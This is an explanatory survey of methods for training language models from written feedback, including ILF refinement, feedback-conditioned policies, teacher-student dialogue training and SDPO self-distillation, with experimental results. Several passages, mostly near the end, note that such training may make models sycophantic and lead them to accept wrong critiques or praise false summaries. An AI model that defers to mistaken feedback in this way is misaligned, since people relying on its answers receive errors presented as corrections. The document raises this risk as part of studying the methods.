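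They also replace R, which nobody can observe, with the selector's score. A refinement can incorporate the comment and still be a poor summary, for instance if it leaves out the six weeks without heating to make room for the landlord's email.

Finally, they keep only the best refinement by letting τ approach 0. With q constant and the scores in the table, the weights are 40.5%, 34.9% and 24.6% when τ is 1, and 81.3%, 18.1% and 0.5% when τ is 0.1. As τ approaches 0, the top refinement gets all the weight and the loss becomes −log π(y_best | x).

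Keeping only the best refinement makes the assumption about q mostly harmless, because at a low enough temperature any gap between two refinements' scores outweighs any fixed difference in how often the refiner produces them. But q determines which refinements there are to choose from. If none of them fixes the fault, the best one still becomes the training target.

Scheurer and colleagues contrast ILF with reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy with the highest reward. They argue that ILF gives users a variety of good answers because it matches a whole distribution. However, as τ approaches 0 the target narrows to the best answer, and each post contributes just one example, so the objective adds little to any variety in the trained model's answers.

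### The 2023 summarisation experiment

Scheurer and colleagues tested ILF on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. An instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-001, wrote the drafts and five refinements of each, and also acted as the selector. They phrased the selector's question in five ways and averaged the scores, because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. They then fine-tuned the largest base GPT-3 model on up to 5,000 refinements.

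For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the drafts and on ideal summaries that the annotators had written for the same posts. Writing a comment took almost as long as writing an ideal summary, at least for texts this short. A comment took 183 seconds on average, an ideal summary 196 seconds and a comparison between two summaries 62 seconds.

Human evaluators ranked the resulting summaries on 698 new posts. The table shows how often each method's summary beat a human-written one, with ties counted as half a win. In "best of 64", a reward model trained on comparison labels picked one of 64 summaries. Scheurer and colleagues tested ILF combined with best of 64 in a second evaluation with a different set of competing summaries.

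| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, no further training | 22.5% | not included |
| Fine-tuning on the drafts | 27.3% | not included |
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| text-davinci-001, best of 64 | higher than all of the above | 45.1% |
| ILF, best of 64 | not included | 50.8% |

ILF led fine-tuning on human summaries by 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 points in the second. The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points, so these leads could be chance, and it is safer to conclude that the two methods did about equally well. That is still a good result for ILF, since evaluators generally rated the human summaries above the refinements.

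The combined method reached human level, but much of its performance came from the comparison labels. Best of 64 alone scored 45.1%, compared with 36.0% for ILF alone. Best of 64 also requires the model to write 64 summaries for every post.

Refinements probably taught the model so much because they resembled text it would already write. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3's average negative log-likelihood was 1.19 on the drafts, 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the human summaries were the least likely under the model. The researchers therefore expected fine-tuning on refinements to change the model less than fine-tuning on human summaries. Fine-tuning on refinements changed it more, with a KL divergence from the original model of 1.10 compared with 0.55, and they could not fully explain why.

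Scheurer and colleagues repeated the procedure for up to three rounds of 100 comments each, fine-tuning the same model further each time. The resulting model did no better than one trained once on the same number of first-round refinements, with win rates of 49.4% after two rounds and 50.9% after three. When they pooled the refinements from all three rounds and trained a new model from scratch, it won 55.6% of the time. They suspect that successive rounds of fine-tuning made the model forget what it had learned earlier.

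### How much the comments contributed

A model might improve a summary for reasons unrelated to the comment. To test for this, the researchers removed parts of the procedure and asked evaluators to compare the results with the drafts. They also asked how often each version addressed the comment's main point.

| Version | Preferred to the draft | Fixed the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
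| Rewritten with the comment, random refinement | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewritten with the comment, selected refinement | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Almost half of the gain over the draft came from simply asking the model to improve its summary. The comment added 4.5 points, and selection added another 5.2. Even after selection, 43% of refinements didn't fix the main fault, and ILF would still have used them as training targets. Annotators who wrote a summary from scratch covered the main point 74.0% of the time.

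The selector was also weak. Evaluators preferred its choice to a random refinement 56.0% of the time, but preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65.0% of the time. The longest refinement was probably often the best, because most comments were about missing information and the drafts were short, averaging 29 tokens compared with 41 for the annotators' summaries. Still, some of ILF's gain may come from teaching the model to write more rather than to choose better content.

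A 2022 version of the method selected the refinement whose embedding, a numerical representation of a text's meaning, was closest to the comment's. This worked when the researchers wrote the comments themselves, often describing what the summary should contain. With the more varied comments from hired annotators, it did no better than chance (48.3%). A reward model trained on 5,000 comparison labels had a 63.3% win rate, so comparisons can help select refinements as well as improve the final answer.

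Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested how well 34 newer models follow comments on 1,000 difficult problems in areas such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and after every attempt the researchers told the model which ones it had missed. Within five attempts, most open models with at least 70 billion parameters and most commercial ones met over 90% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.1 met 98.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, improved by only 28.7 points. These comments were unusually easy to follow because they listed exactly what the grader would check.

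Without comments, even the strongest models barely improved in *RefineBench*. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over its attempts and ended up meeting 31.3% of the criteria. This is compatible with the 2023 result, where rewriting without a comment won 59.4% of the time, because those rewrites started from an older model's short summaries, which had obvious room for improvement. The models in *RefineBench* couldn't find the faults unaided.

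A better refiner reduces the risk of a misread comment in ILF but doesn't remove it. If the selector had picked the summary in which the landlord agreed to restore the heating, fine-tuning would have treated that false statement as an example to learn from, and no later step would have checked it against the comment again.

### Selecting by running the program

Engineers can test whether refined code works instead of relying on a model's judgment. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to 974 basic Python problems. One problem is to find the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added up the first three numbers. An annotator pointed out that it should ignore negative numbers and zero, and the repaired program removed them before sorting.

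The model, CodeGen-Mono, had 6.1 billion parameters. On problems where all 30 of its original programs had failed, its first attempt at a repair worked only 2.0% of the time. The success rate fell to 0.4% when the researchers gave it comments on other problems, so the model was making some use of the right ones. They then trained a separate copy to make the repairs, using 44 examples that each contained a faulty program, a human comment and a human repair. This raised the success rate on new problems to 19%. With 30 tries per problem, the trained copy solved 78 of 128 problems (61%), which gave the researchers 78 correct programs for training the original model.

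After fine-tuning on those 78 programs, the model's first attempt solved 36% of the test problems, up from 26%. Fine-tuning on the collection's reference solutions gave 22%, and fine-tuning on human repairs gave 33%. The test set had only 100 problems, so the three-point lead over human repairs is weak evidence, but the 14-point lead over the reference solutions is more convincing. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the reference solutions were too unlike the model's own code for the model to learn much from them.

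Chen and colleagues also found that the refiner succeeded less often as the number of bugs in a comment rose, and human comments covered 1.8 bugs on average. Annotators took an average of 27 minutes to write a comment and a repair, which cost $23 per example. When an OpenAI model wrote both instead, the fine-tuned model solved only 19% to 25% of the test problems. Using model-written comments has since become a field of its own, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a chat assistant, includes a similar rewriting step.

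*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) combined the summarisation and programming studies and concluded that ILF is more effective and needs fewer examples than training on demonstrations alone. The programming results support this conclusion better than the summarisation results, where the two methods were nearly tied.

### Keeping the comment in the training example

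Because ILF discards the comment, the model never learns to connect a fault with its description. Jin, Mehri and colleagues at Amazon tested what is lost by discarding it in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023). They collected 1,000 answers of mixed quality and had annotators write a critique of each, listing its strengths and weaknesses, and a revised answer that could change only what the critique mentioned.

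They then fine-tuned models on the same data in three formats. The first contained only the prompt and the revision, as in ILF. The second added the original answer, and the third also included the critique. A model trained on the third format wrote an answer, criticised it and then revised it. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the first model 64.0% of the time and to those of the second 54.0% of the time, so most of the gain came from including the original answer rather than the critique. The models that revised their work also wrote more text for each question, and that extra computation may explain part of their lead.

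The best model, based on the open Falcon-40B-Instruct, could also improve other models' answers. Its revisions of ChatGPT's answers beat the originals 56.6% of the time after one round and 65.9% after five, with GPT-4 as the judge. With human judges, the first-round figure was 58.2%. The revisions didn't help with mathematics, coding, estimation or writing prompts, and the training data contained no examples of the first three.

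Scheurer and colleagues got the opposite result when they kept the comments. They trained GPT-3 to take a draft and produce both a comment and a refinement, and the refinements beat human summaries only 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for ILF. They attributed this to the difficulty of generating both texts, and suggested that the model, the amount of data or the training settings might be responsible. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. For instance, Jin and colleagues used revisions written by people, while Scheurer and colleagues used refinements written by a model.

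In both cases, the model had to write its own critique when answering new prompts, and this seems to be the hard part. On a scale from 1 to 5, with ChatGPT as the judge, Jin and colleagues' best model scored 3.2 for finding the known faults in an answer but 4.9 for following a critique it was given. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a model criticises and revises its own answers, and most failures also came from wrong feedback rather than faulty rewriting.

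In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used comments on a much larger scale. More than 7,000 annotators commented on answers, and other annotators edited the answers to fit the comments. The dataset contains comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461. The researchers trained one model to write comments and a separate one to make the edits, and ran both whenever a user asked a question. In March 2025, with a 70-billion-parameter model writing the first drafts, the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 (92.3) and OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4), two of the leading models of the time.

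Wang and colleagues found that human editors in the early stages often ignored the comments and changed whatever they personally disliked. The editing model often copied the original answer unchanged. Human edits usually keep most of the opening words, so a model can predict most of the target correctly by copying. Any method based on rewriting could face these two problems. The researchers countered both by training the model to prefer good edits to unchanged copies and to edits that ignored the comments.

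### Learning from the rejected draft

ILF also discards the draft, so the model trains on good answers but gets no signal that its own answer was worse. A prompt whose refinements all fail the selection provides no training data. Recent work has mostly kept the rewriting step and changed what happens afterwards.

Training a model to prefer its rewritten answers over its drafts can improve it when fine-tuning on the rewritten answers alone does not. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote 277 of its own answers to fit annotators' comments on particular passages. Human evaluators compared how the models answered 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers alone gave a rating of 1377, about the same as the untrained model's 1383. Further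 preference training on pairs of draft and rewritten answer raised the rating to 1612. On the standard Elo scale, a model with that lead would be expected to beat either of the other two about four times in five.

Plain fine-tuning may have failed partly because the dataset was small. Scheurer and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3 on 100 refinements worked no better than fine-tuning it on 100 unimproved drafts, but that larger numbers helped. Training on the pairs worked much better with the same 277 answers. It also beat training on ordinary comparisons between two independent answers, which reached only 1465, although the evaluation was small and the confidence intervals are wide.

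Training on pairs is also risky because the two answers may be almost identical. When the researchers used DPO on pairs that differed by a single edit, training sometimes collapsed completely. They got their best results with a variant designed for similar answers.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* brings the rewriting step into reinforcement learning. In its framework, ILF-style fine-tuning is the special case where a correct refinement has a weight of 1 and an incorrect one a weight of 0. The paper's self-distillation method subtracts the average success rate of the model's first attempts from each weight. If that rate is 25%, a correct refinement gets a weight of +0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25, so training makes the incorrect one less likely. At 90%, a correct refinement gets only +0.10, because the model has little left to learn from the comments.

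The researchers also tested ILF's assumption that the weights are constant. They could calculate the correct weight, which is the probability of the refinement without the comment divided by its probability with the comment. But this ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each token in a 50-token answer is 10% less likely without the comment, the weight is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, while another answer's weight may be hundreds of times larger. A few samples then dominate training. Ignoring the weights introduced some bias but made training more stable and gave better results than using them, even when their size was limited.

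On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, the self-distillation method raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-attempt accuracy from 6% to 80%, compared with 37% for reinforcement learning from scores alone. The gap was much smaller on a standard set of mathematics problems, where self-distillation scored 55% and the score-only method 53%. ILF-style fine-tuning did worse than self-distillation on both tasks. So did a version that replaced the comments with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct, which suggests that the content of the comments mattered. All the comments came from a larger model, and human comments might be less consistent.

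Other recent methods keep the refiner but change the source of its comments. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a trained critic summarises in words how an agent's later steps are likely to go. A refiner uses that summary to revise the agent's action, and the agent learns to imitate the refiner. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines comments on several attempts at the same task, so a refinement can draw on mistakes made in any of them. This method was about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning from scores alone.

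Sometimes the user has already done the rewriting, so no refiner is needed. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses the changes people make to the output of writing and coding assistants, much as some dialogue systems train on corrected replies. The edited text can be a fine-tuning target or the preferred response in a preference pair, and combining several types of feedback worked better than using one.

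Another approach trains a reward model on the feedback instead of rewriting answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), experts score a model's answers and write detailed comments on them. The researchers use the resulting reward model to train the language model, pausing occasionally to collect more comments and update the reward model. Reward models trained only on the experts' scores were much less robust. Unlike a rewritten answer, which gives one good answer to one prompt, a reward model can score every answer produced during training, as long as it stays accurate as those answers change.

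## Giving the comment to the model as an input

Feedback-conditioned training keeps the comment, which rewriting methods discard. Jin and colleagues trained on a draft, a critique and a revision together. Other researchers train the model to produce the answer that the comment describes, even when that answer is bad. Once the model has learned which answers go with praise, a user can ask for a good answer by putting praise in the prompt.

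### Ratings turned into words

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, turned comparison labels into sentences. For the forum post about the rent, the training text would look like this:

> *(the post)* A worse summary: Tenant had no heating for six weeks and wants to know if she can pay less rent. A good summary: Landlord agreed by email to lower rent for six weeks without heating, but the agent demands full payment.

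The model learns to predict the words of both summaries, but not the phrases "A worse summary" and "A good summary", because learning to write them would interfere with its own answers. The two summaries often overlap, so the model could do well by copying the first into the second. To discourage this, the researchers randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens. After training, users can request the better kind of answer by including the word "Good" in the prompt.

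Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 45.3% of the time and those of a model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model 30.8% of the time, and called the rest ties. The smallest models did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The wording of the feedback contributed little. When evaluators compared models trained with full phrases to models trained with only "Good" and "Bad", 74.3% of the comparisons were ties, 15.1% favoured the full phrases and 10.6% favoured the single words. The phrases came from templates filled in from ratings rather than from comments written by people.

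Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, put the feedback before the prompt and trained in rounds. Their method is called ALT. The model answers a set of prompts, a reward model sorts the answers into five bands from "Excellent" to "Horrible", and the model trains to produce each answer y from its label f and the prompt x. The loss is

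−log π(y | f, x) + β KL(π₀ ‖ π) − α H(π)

The second term keeps the model π close to the starting model π₀, and the third rewards entropy H, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. From the second round on, every prompt the model answers has "Excellent" in front of it. Some of the answers are mediocre and are labeled as such, which corrects what the model has learned "Excellent" to mean.

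An earlier method, Quark, used the same five bands but marked each with a newly invented token instead of a word such as "Excellent". In comparisons with summaries from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, Quark's summaries won 36% of the time and ALT's won 50%. ALT matched PPO with about 19,000 training prompts instead of 116,000. "Excellent" identifies the top band no more precisely than an invented token does, so ALT's gain over Quark must come from what the model had already learned about the word.

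The researchers also reported that ALT cut toxic output by 62% compared with PPO, but this figure is probably inflated. The PPO result came from an earlier paper, and the toxicity-scoring service had changed since then. Rescoring Quark with the newer version lowered its toxicity score from 0.196 to 0.148. ALT scored 0.082 on the newer version, still a clear improvement over Quark.

ALT did not improve the model when GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments on summaries. After six rounds, the model won only 51% of comparisons with the version it started from. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect that the feedback was too inconsistent, since GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary.

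### The feedback-conditional policy

The following year, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, got free-form comments to work. Their feedback-conditional policy starts from a question of probability: if a reader made comment c about a summary of post x, which summary was the reader probably looking at? Let π_ref(o | x) be the probability that the starting model writes summary o, and p(c | x, o) the probability that the reader responds to it with c. Bayes' rule gives

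P(o | x, c) = π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o) / Σ π_ref(o′ | x) × p(c | x, o′)

where the sum runs over all possible summaries o′. The invented numbers below show the calculation for the comment "Clear, and it has everything that matters."

| Summary | Probability before | Chance of this comment | Product | Probability given the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant had no heating and wants to pay less rent | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 28% |
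| Landlord agreed to lower rent, but the agent demands full payment | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 64% |
| Landlord agreed to restore the heating | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 8% |

Conditioning on praise raises the probability of the good summary from 10% to 64%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach the same policy if the reward were log p(c | x, o) and β were 1. Conditioning uses this reward implicitly, so nobody has to calculate it, which is useful because nobody can work out the probability that a person would make one particular remark.

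Luo and colleagues approximate P by maximising the average of log π(o | x, c) over collected answers and comments. This is supervised fine-tuning with the comment in the prompt. For the rent post, the training text is:

> *(marker: expected feedback begins)* You left out that the landlord had already agreed. *(marker: expected feedback ends)* *(the post)* Tenant had no heating for six weeks and wants to know if she can pay less rent.

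The model trains only on producing the last sentence, the flawed draft. Tayal and colleagues describe feedback-conditioned training as learning to map a critique to a correction, a description that fits Jin and colleagues' format. ALT and the feedback-conditional policy instead learn to map a comment to the answer it was written about, so nobody has to write a refinement.

When the model is in use, the prompt contains a positive comment, such as "Short, and it includes what the landlord promised." Luo and colleagues hope that the model can satisfy such a comment even if no summary in its training data received it. For example, one training summary may have received the comment "includes the agreement but rambles" and another "short, but misses the agreement". Luo and colleagues compare this ability to that of image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean by combining things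 they have seen separately. Their main experiments measure accuracy on reasoning problems, so they don't test this idea directly.

### Two stages of training

Luo and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with no instruction training. In the offline stage, the model wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers and picked one of each per problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on both answers, and the researchers trained Qwen on all the pairs.

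In the online stage, the model answers new problems with a positive comment in the prompt. GPT-5-nano then comments on the answer, and the model trains on the answer with this new comment. If the positive comment was "correct and clear" but the answer was muddled, the model learns to associate the muddled answer with criticism.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

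| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method scores 0.3 points higher than the best score-based method in each column, which is effectively a tie. GRPO used scores that GPT-5-nano gave alongside its comments, so both methods learned from the same judge. Final answers in mathematics can also be checked exactly, but the comparison doesn't include rewards from such checks.

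Luo and colleagues present the method as free of verifiers, scores and filtering, but in their experiment they selected problems by whether the answers were correct and chose the positive comments by GPT-5-nano's scores.

The direction of training mattered a lot. Critique fine-tuning trains a model to write the comment when given the answer, much like Weston's forward prediction. A model trained this way on the same short comments scored 9.1% in mathematics, far below the untrained model, though Luo and colleagues note that the method can work well with detailed critiques.

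The quality of the comments mattered less. In a smaller version of the experiment, the model reached 35.3% accuracy after training with comments in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with casual comments, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". Both are well above the untrained model's 27.0%. That is encouraging for developers who have mostly casual complaints, although GPT-5-nano wrote the casual comments too.

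### What the comment controls

The comment in the prompt strongly affects how well a feedback-conditional policy performs. On 500 mathematics problems, the model scored 68.5% when the prompt contained a fully positive comment and 17.1% when it contained "Incoherent and incomplete. Random and unfocused. Unclear and disorganized." The untrained model scored 63.8%, so training on bad answers didn't stop the model from giving good ones when the prompt contained a positive comment. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen scored about the same whichever comment it received.

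Comments give only imprecise control over the output. One comment described an answer as correct and clear but slightly wordy, with superfluous code. With this comment in the prompt, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% with full praise. Accuracy also fell to 53.9%, even though the comment called the answer correct. The training answers that received such comments may have been worse in other ways, which the model would then reproduce along with the code.

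Comments about length caused another problem in the online stage. When the prompts included praise for conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, GPT-5-nano generated comments praising their conciseness, and training made the next answers shorter still. Luo and colleagues stopped this by removing such comments from the prompts.

### Practising with a teacher

A feedback-conditional policy uses old comments to improve its first answer to a new prompt. Klissarov and colleagues instead wanted a model to make better use of a comment that arrives during a conversation.

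One paper turned problems with known solutions into dialogues between a student model and a teacher model. A program checks the student's answer. If it is wrong, the teacher, which can see the solution, gives a hint and the student tries again. Reinforcement learning updates the student's weights, with a reward of 1 for reaching the right answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise. The teacher can be a copy of the student because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. Checks with text matching and a judge model flagged teachers for revealing the solution in 0.3% of cases.

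Klissarov and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on competition mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on single answers improved the first attempt as much as dialogue training did, but only the dialogue-trained model pulled further ahead as it received more hints. The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder problems, and over several turns it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult applied mathematics benchmark.

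One pair of dialogues shows the difference. The problem asked how the solution of a differential equation behaves at large distances, and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly assumed that the solution shrinks to zero. When the teacher questioned this assumption, the original model repeated its answer twice ("stick with my answer"), the second time without any reasoning. The trained model tried a solution that approaches a constant, chose the wrong constant, and found the right one after a second hint.

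In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to test which parts of the training matter. Social meta-learning is a term from child development for learning how to learn from other people. Reinforcement learning on live dialogues worked much better than supervised fine-tuning on a fixed collection of successful ones. To check whether dialogue training did better only because it generated more text, they gave single-answer reinforcement learning four times as many attempts per problem. The single-answer method matched dialogue training on the first turn but fell behind on later turns.

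The training dialogues had at most four turns, but in tests the model kept improving for up to ten. A stronger teacher gave more useful hints during the tests but made little difference during training, so developers can train with a teacher no more capable than the student.

### Transfer to other tasks

Models trained only on mathematics also made better use of feedback on other tasks. The first three rows below come from Klissarov and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the last from Cook and colleagues' with Gemma 3 12B.

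| Test | No further training | Single-answer reinforcement learning | Dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI), with a teacher | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming, with a teacher | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguistics puzzles, with a teacher | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Mathematics problems revealed piece by piece | 62.7% | 63.7% | 69.9% |

The linguistics puzzles account for about two thirds of the total gain in the first three rows, so the average gain of seven points overstates the gain on the other two. In the last test, a simulated user reveals one more piece of the problem at each turn. When Cook and colleagues presented the same problems whole, the two kinds of reinforcement learning scored about the same (94.4% and 94.1%), so the gain in this test comes from handling the conversation better.

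Klissarov and colleagues also tested the models on ten interactive tasks without a teacher, including Wordle, poker and mazes. The dialogue-trained model beat both alternatives on seven of them and scored nearly five points higher than the original model on average. Two tasks, mazes and a word-grouping game, accounted for about two thirds of that gain. Its score on a code-editing task fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

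Dialogue training alone did little to teach the models to ask for missing information. Cook and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions. The model could see the solution when it wrote these questions, so that it would ask for useful information. After this stage and reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question when it was given a problem in pieces.

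### Correcting mistakes without a teacher

Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student to predict the teacher's hints from the attempt alone, without seeing the solution. When the student later criticised and revised its own attempts, it outperformed a model that received hints from a teacher with the solution. They suggest that training on such a teacher's criticism prevents the loops that occur when a model gives itself biased feedback.

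This result is surprising because models usually gain little from criticising themselves. The result comes from problems with checkable answers, but no program can check whether the latest revision of a forum summary includes what matters.

Dialogue training helps a model adopt corrections faster, but the corrections are still lost when the conversation ends. Klissarov and colleagues leave open how to turn what a model learns in a conversation into lasting knowledge.

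### Keeping the information and obeying the comment

The main argument for conditioning is that it discards none of the comment, but a model can make little use of a comment in its context. Training rewards the model for using a comment only as far as it helps predict the answer. Results so far suggest that free-form comments can work as well as scores from the same judge, but don't yet show a clear advantage for comments.

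Some information also goes unused after training because the prompts mostly contain general praise. If the praise doesn't mention concessions, it doesn't direct the model to look for the landlord's email. Self-distillation avoids this problem because it doesn't need a comment in the prompt after training.

Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones. The feedback-conditional policy has this risk because the term p(c | x, o) measures how often people praise an answer, which may differ from how good it is. Suppose readers in the rent example didn't check the post and praised the false summary about the heating half the time instead of one time in twenty. The false summary's probability given praise would rise from 8% to 47%, ahead of the accurate summary at 37%. Luo and colleagues assume that the feedback is "non-deceptive",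 but readers can praise a false summary without meaning to deceive.

In dialogue training, the teacher, who can see the solution, comments only on wrong answers because the conversation ends as soon as the student is right. The student therefore never earns a reward for defending a correct answer against a mistaken comment. Klissarov and colleagues say their method might encourage sycophancy and call for further study.

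One of their dialogues is somewhat reassuring because the student checked the teacher's comment before accepting it. The teacher objected to a term in the student's equation. The student at first thought the equation was correct, but it worked through the equation again at a different scale and concluded that the teacher was right. Checking comments this way would also help when the teacher is wrong, but the training doesn't require it, since a student that accepted every hint without checking would have done just as well whenever the hint was right. The original model's refusal to change its answer counted as a failure in these tests, but it would have been the right response to a wrong hint.

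## Using the comment to correct individual words

Self-distillation stores the effect of a comment in the model's weights, so the effect persists after the conversation ends. It also aims to change only the words at fault, which training on a single score cannot do.

### One score for every token

In reinforcement learning, a token's advantage measures how much better or worse it is than the alternatives, and training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which in its simplest form is the answer's score minus the average score in its group.

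Suppose a model writes four summaries of the rent post and only one mentions the landlord's agreement. That summary scores 1, the others score 0, and the average is 0.25. If one of the others is "Tenant had no heating for six weeks and wants to know if she can pay less rent", every token of it gets an advantage of −0.25, including the accurate words about the heating. Every token of the good summary gets +0.75, including any clumsy ones.

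These errors average out over many samples, because accurate words also appear in summaries that score well. The averaging is slow, though, and gets slower as answers grow longer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, points out that one signal at the end of an answer has to account for hundreds of tokens.

### Scoring the same answer twice

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which gives each token its own advantage. The model acts as the student when it answers a question, and as the teacher when it re-scores that answer with feedback, such as an error message or a judge's comment, added to its prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

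The loss adds up the KL divergence between the two over all positions t:

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ stopgrad[ π(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] )

The stopgrad operator holds the teacher fixed during each update. Without it, training could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. The gradient has the same form as in GRPO, except that the advantage now differs for each candidate token v at each position:

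Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They asked it for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote:

`return list(range(1, n + 1))`

In Python, `range(1, n + 1)` stops just before n + 1, so the list includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n," so the fix is to delete `+ 1`. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

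| Token the student wrote | Probability without the comment | Probability with the comment | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| n | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| + | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| 1 (after the plus sign) | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

The plus sign gets almost all of the penalty. The "1" after it gets little, because "1" is still the obvious next token after a plus sign. SDPO also adjusts tokens that the student didn't write. If the comment raises the probability of closing the brackets straight after "n" from 0.04 to 0.88, the closing brackets get an advantage of +3.09. So the comment makes the mistake less likely and the correction more likely, although it doesn't mention brackets or plus signs. In the real example, the teacher's probabilities also differed substantially from the student's at only a few tokens.

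The direction of the KL divergence affects how quickly the student learns the replacement. The loss above weights each token by the student's probability, so tokens to which the student gives low probability contribute little. With the invented numbers, the first update pushes the raw score of the plus sign down by 0.23 and that of the closing brackets up by 0.20. If the divergence ran from teacher to student instead, the pushes would be 0.85 and 0.84. If the student had given the brackets a probability of only 0.0004, the upward push would be 0.004 with the loss above and 0.88 with the teacher-to-student divergence.

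On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which other researchers proposed within days of SDPO, gives the teacher a reference solution instead of feedback. It uses the teacher-to-student direction, which its developers found consistently gave the strongest gains, according to Robert and Qader. Hübotter and colleagues settled on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, because it made training more stable.

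### How much of the gain came from the words

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The model trained on the same problems it was tested on, with feedback from half of the unit tests, while the final score used all of them. The results therefore show how fast the model learned these problems. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 (40.5%), which had no such practice, is little evidence of general coding ability.

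SDPO's lead over GRPO could come from the extra information in the feedback or from assigning blame to the right tokens. To separate the two, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, but by less than the full method, so both factors contributed.

They also varied what the teacher received. An "own solution" is a correct answer that the student wrote in another attempt at the same problem.

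| What the teacher received | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Own solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With only error messages and test results, the student reached 39.9%, slightly below where GRPO finished after 80 steps. Most of SDPO's lead therefore depended on combining the messages with a correct solution. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt made the results worse because the teacher tended to repeat it.

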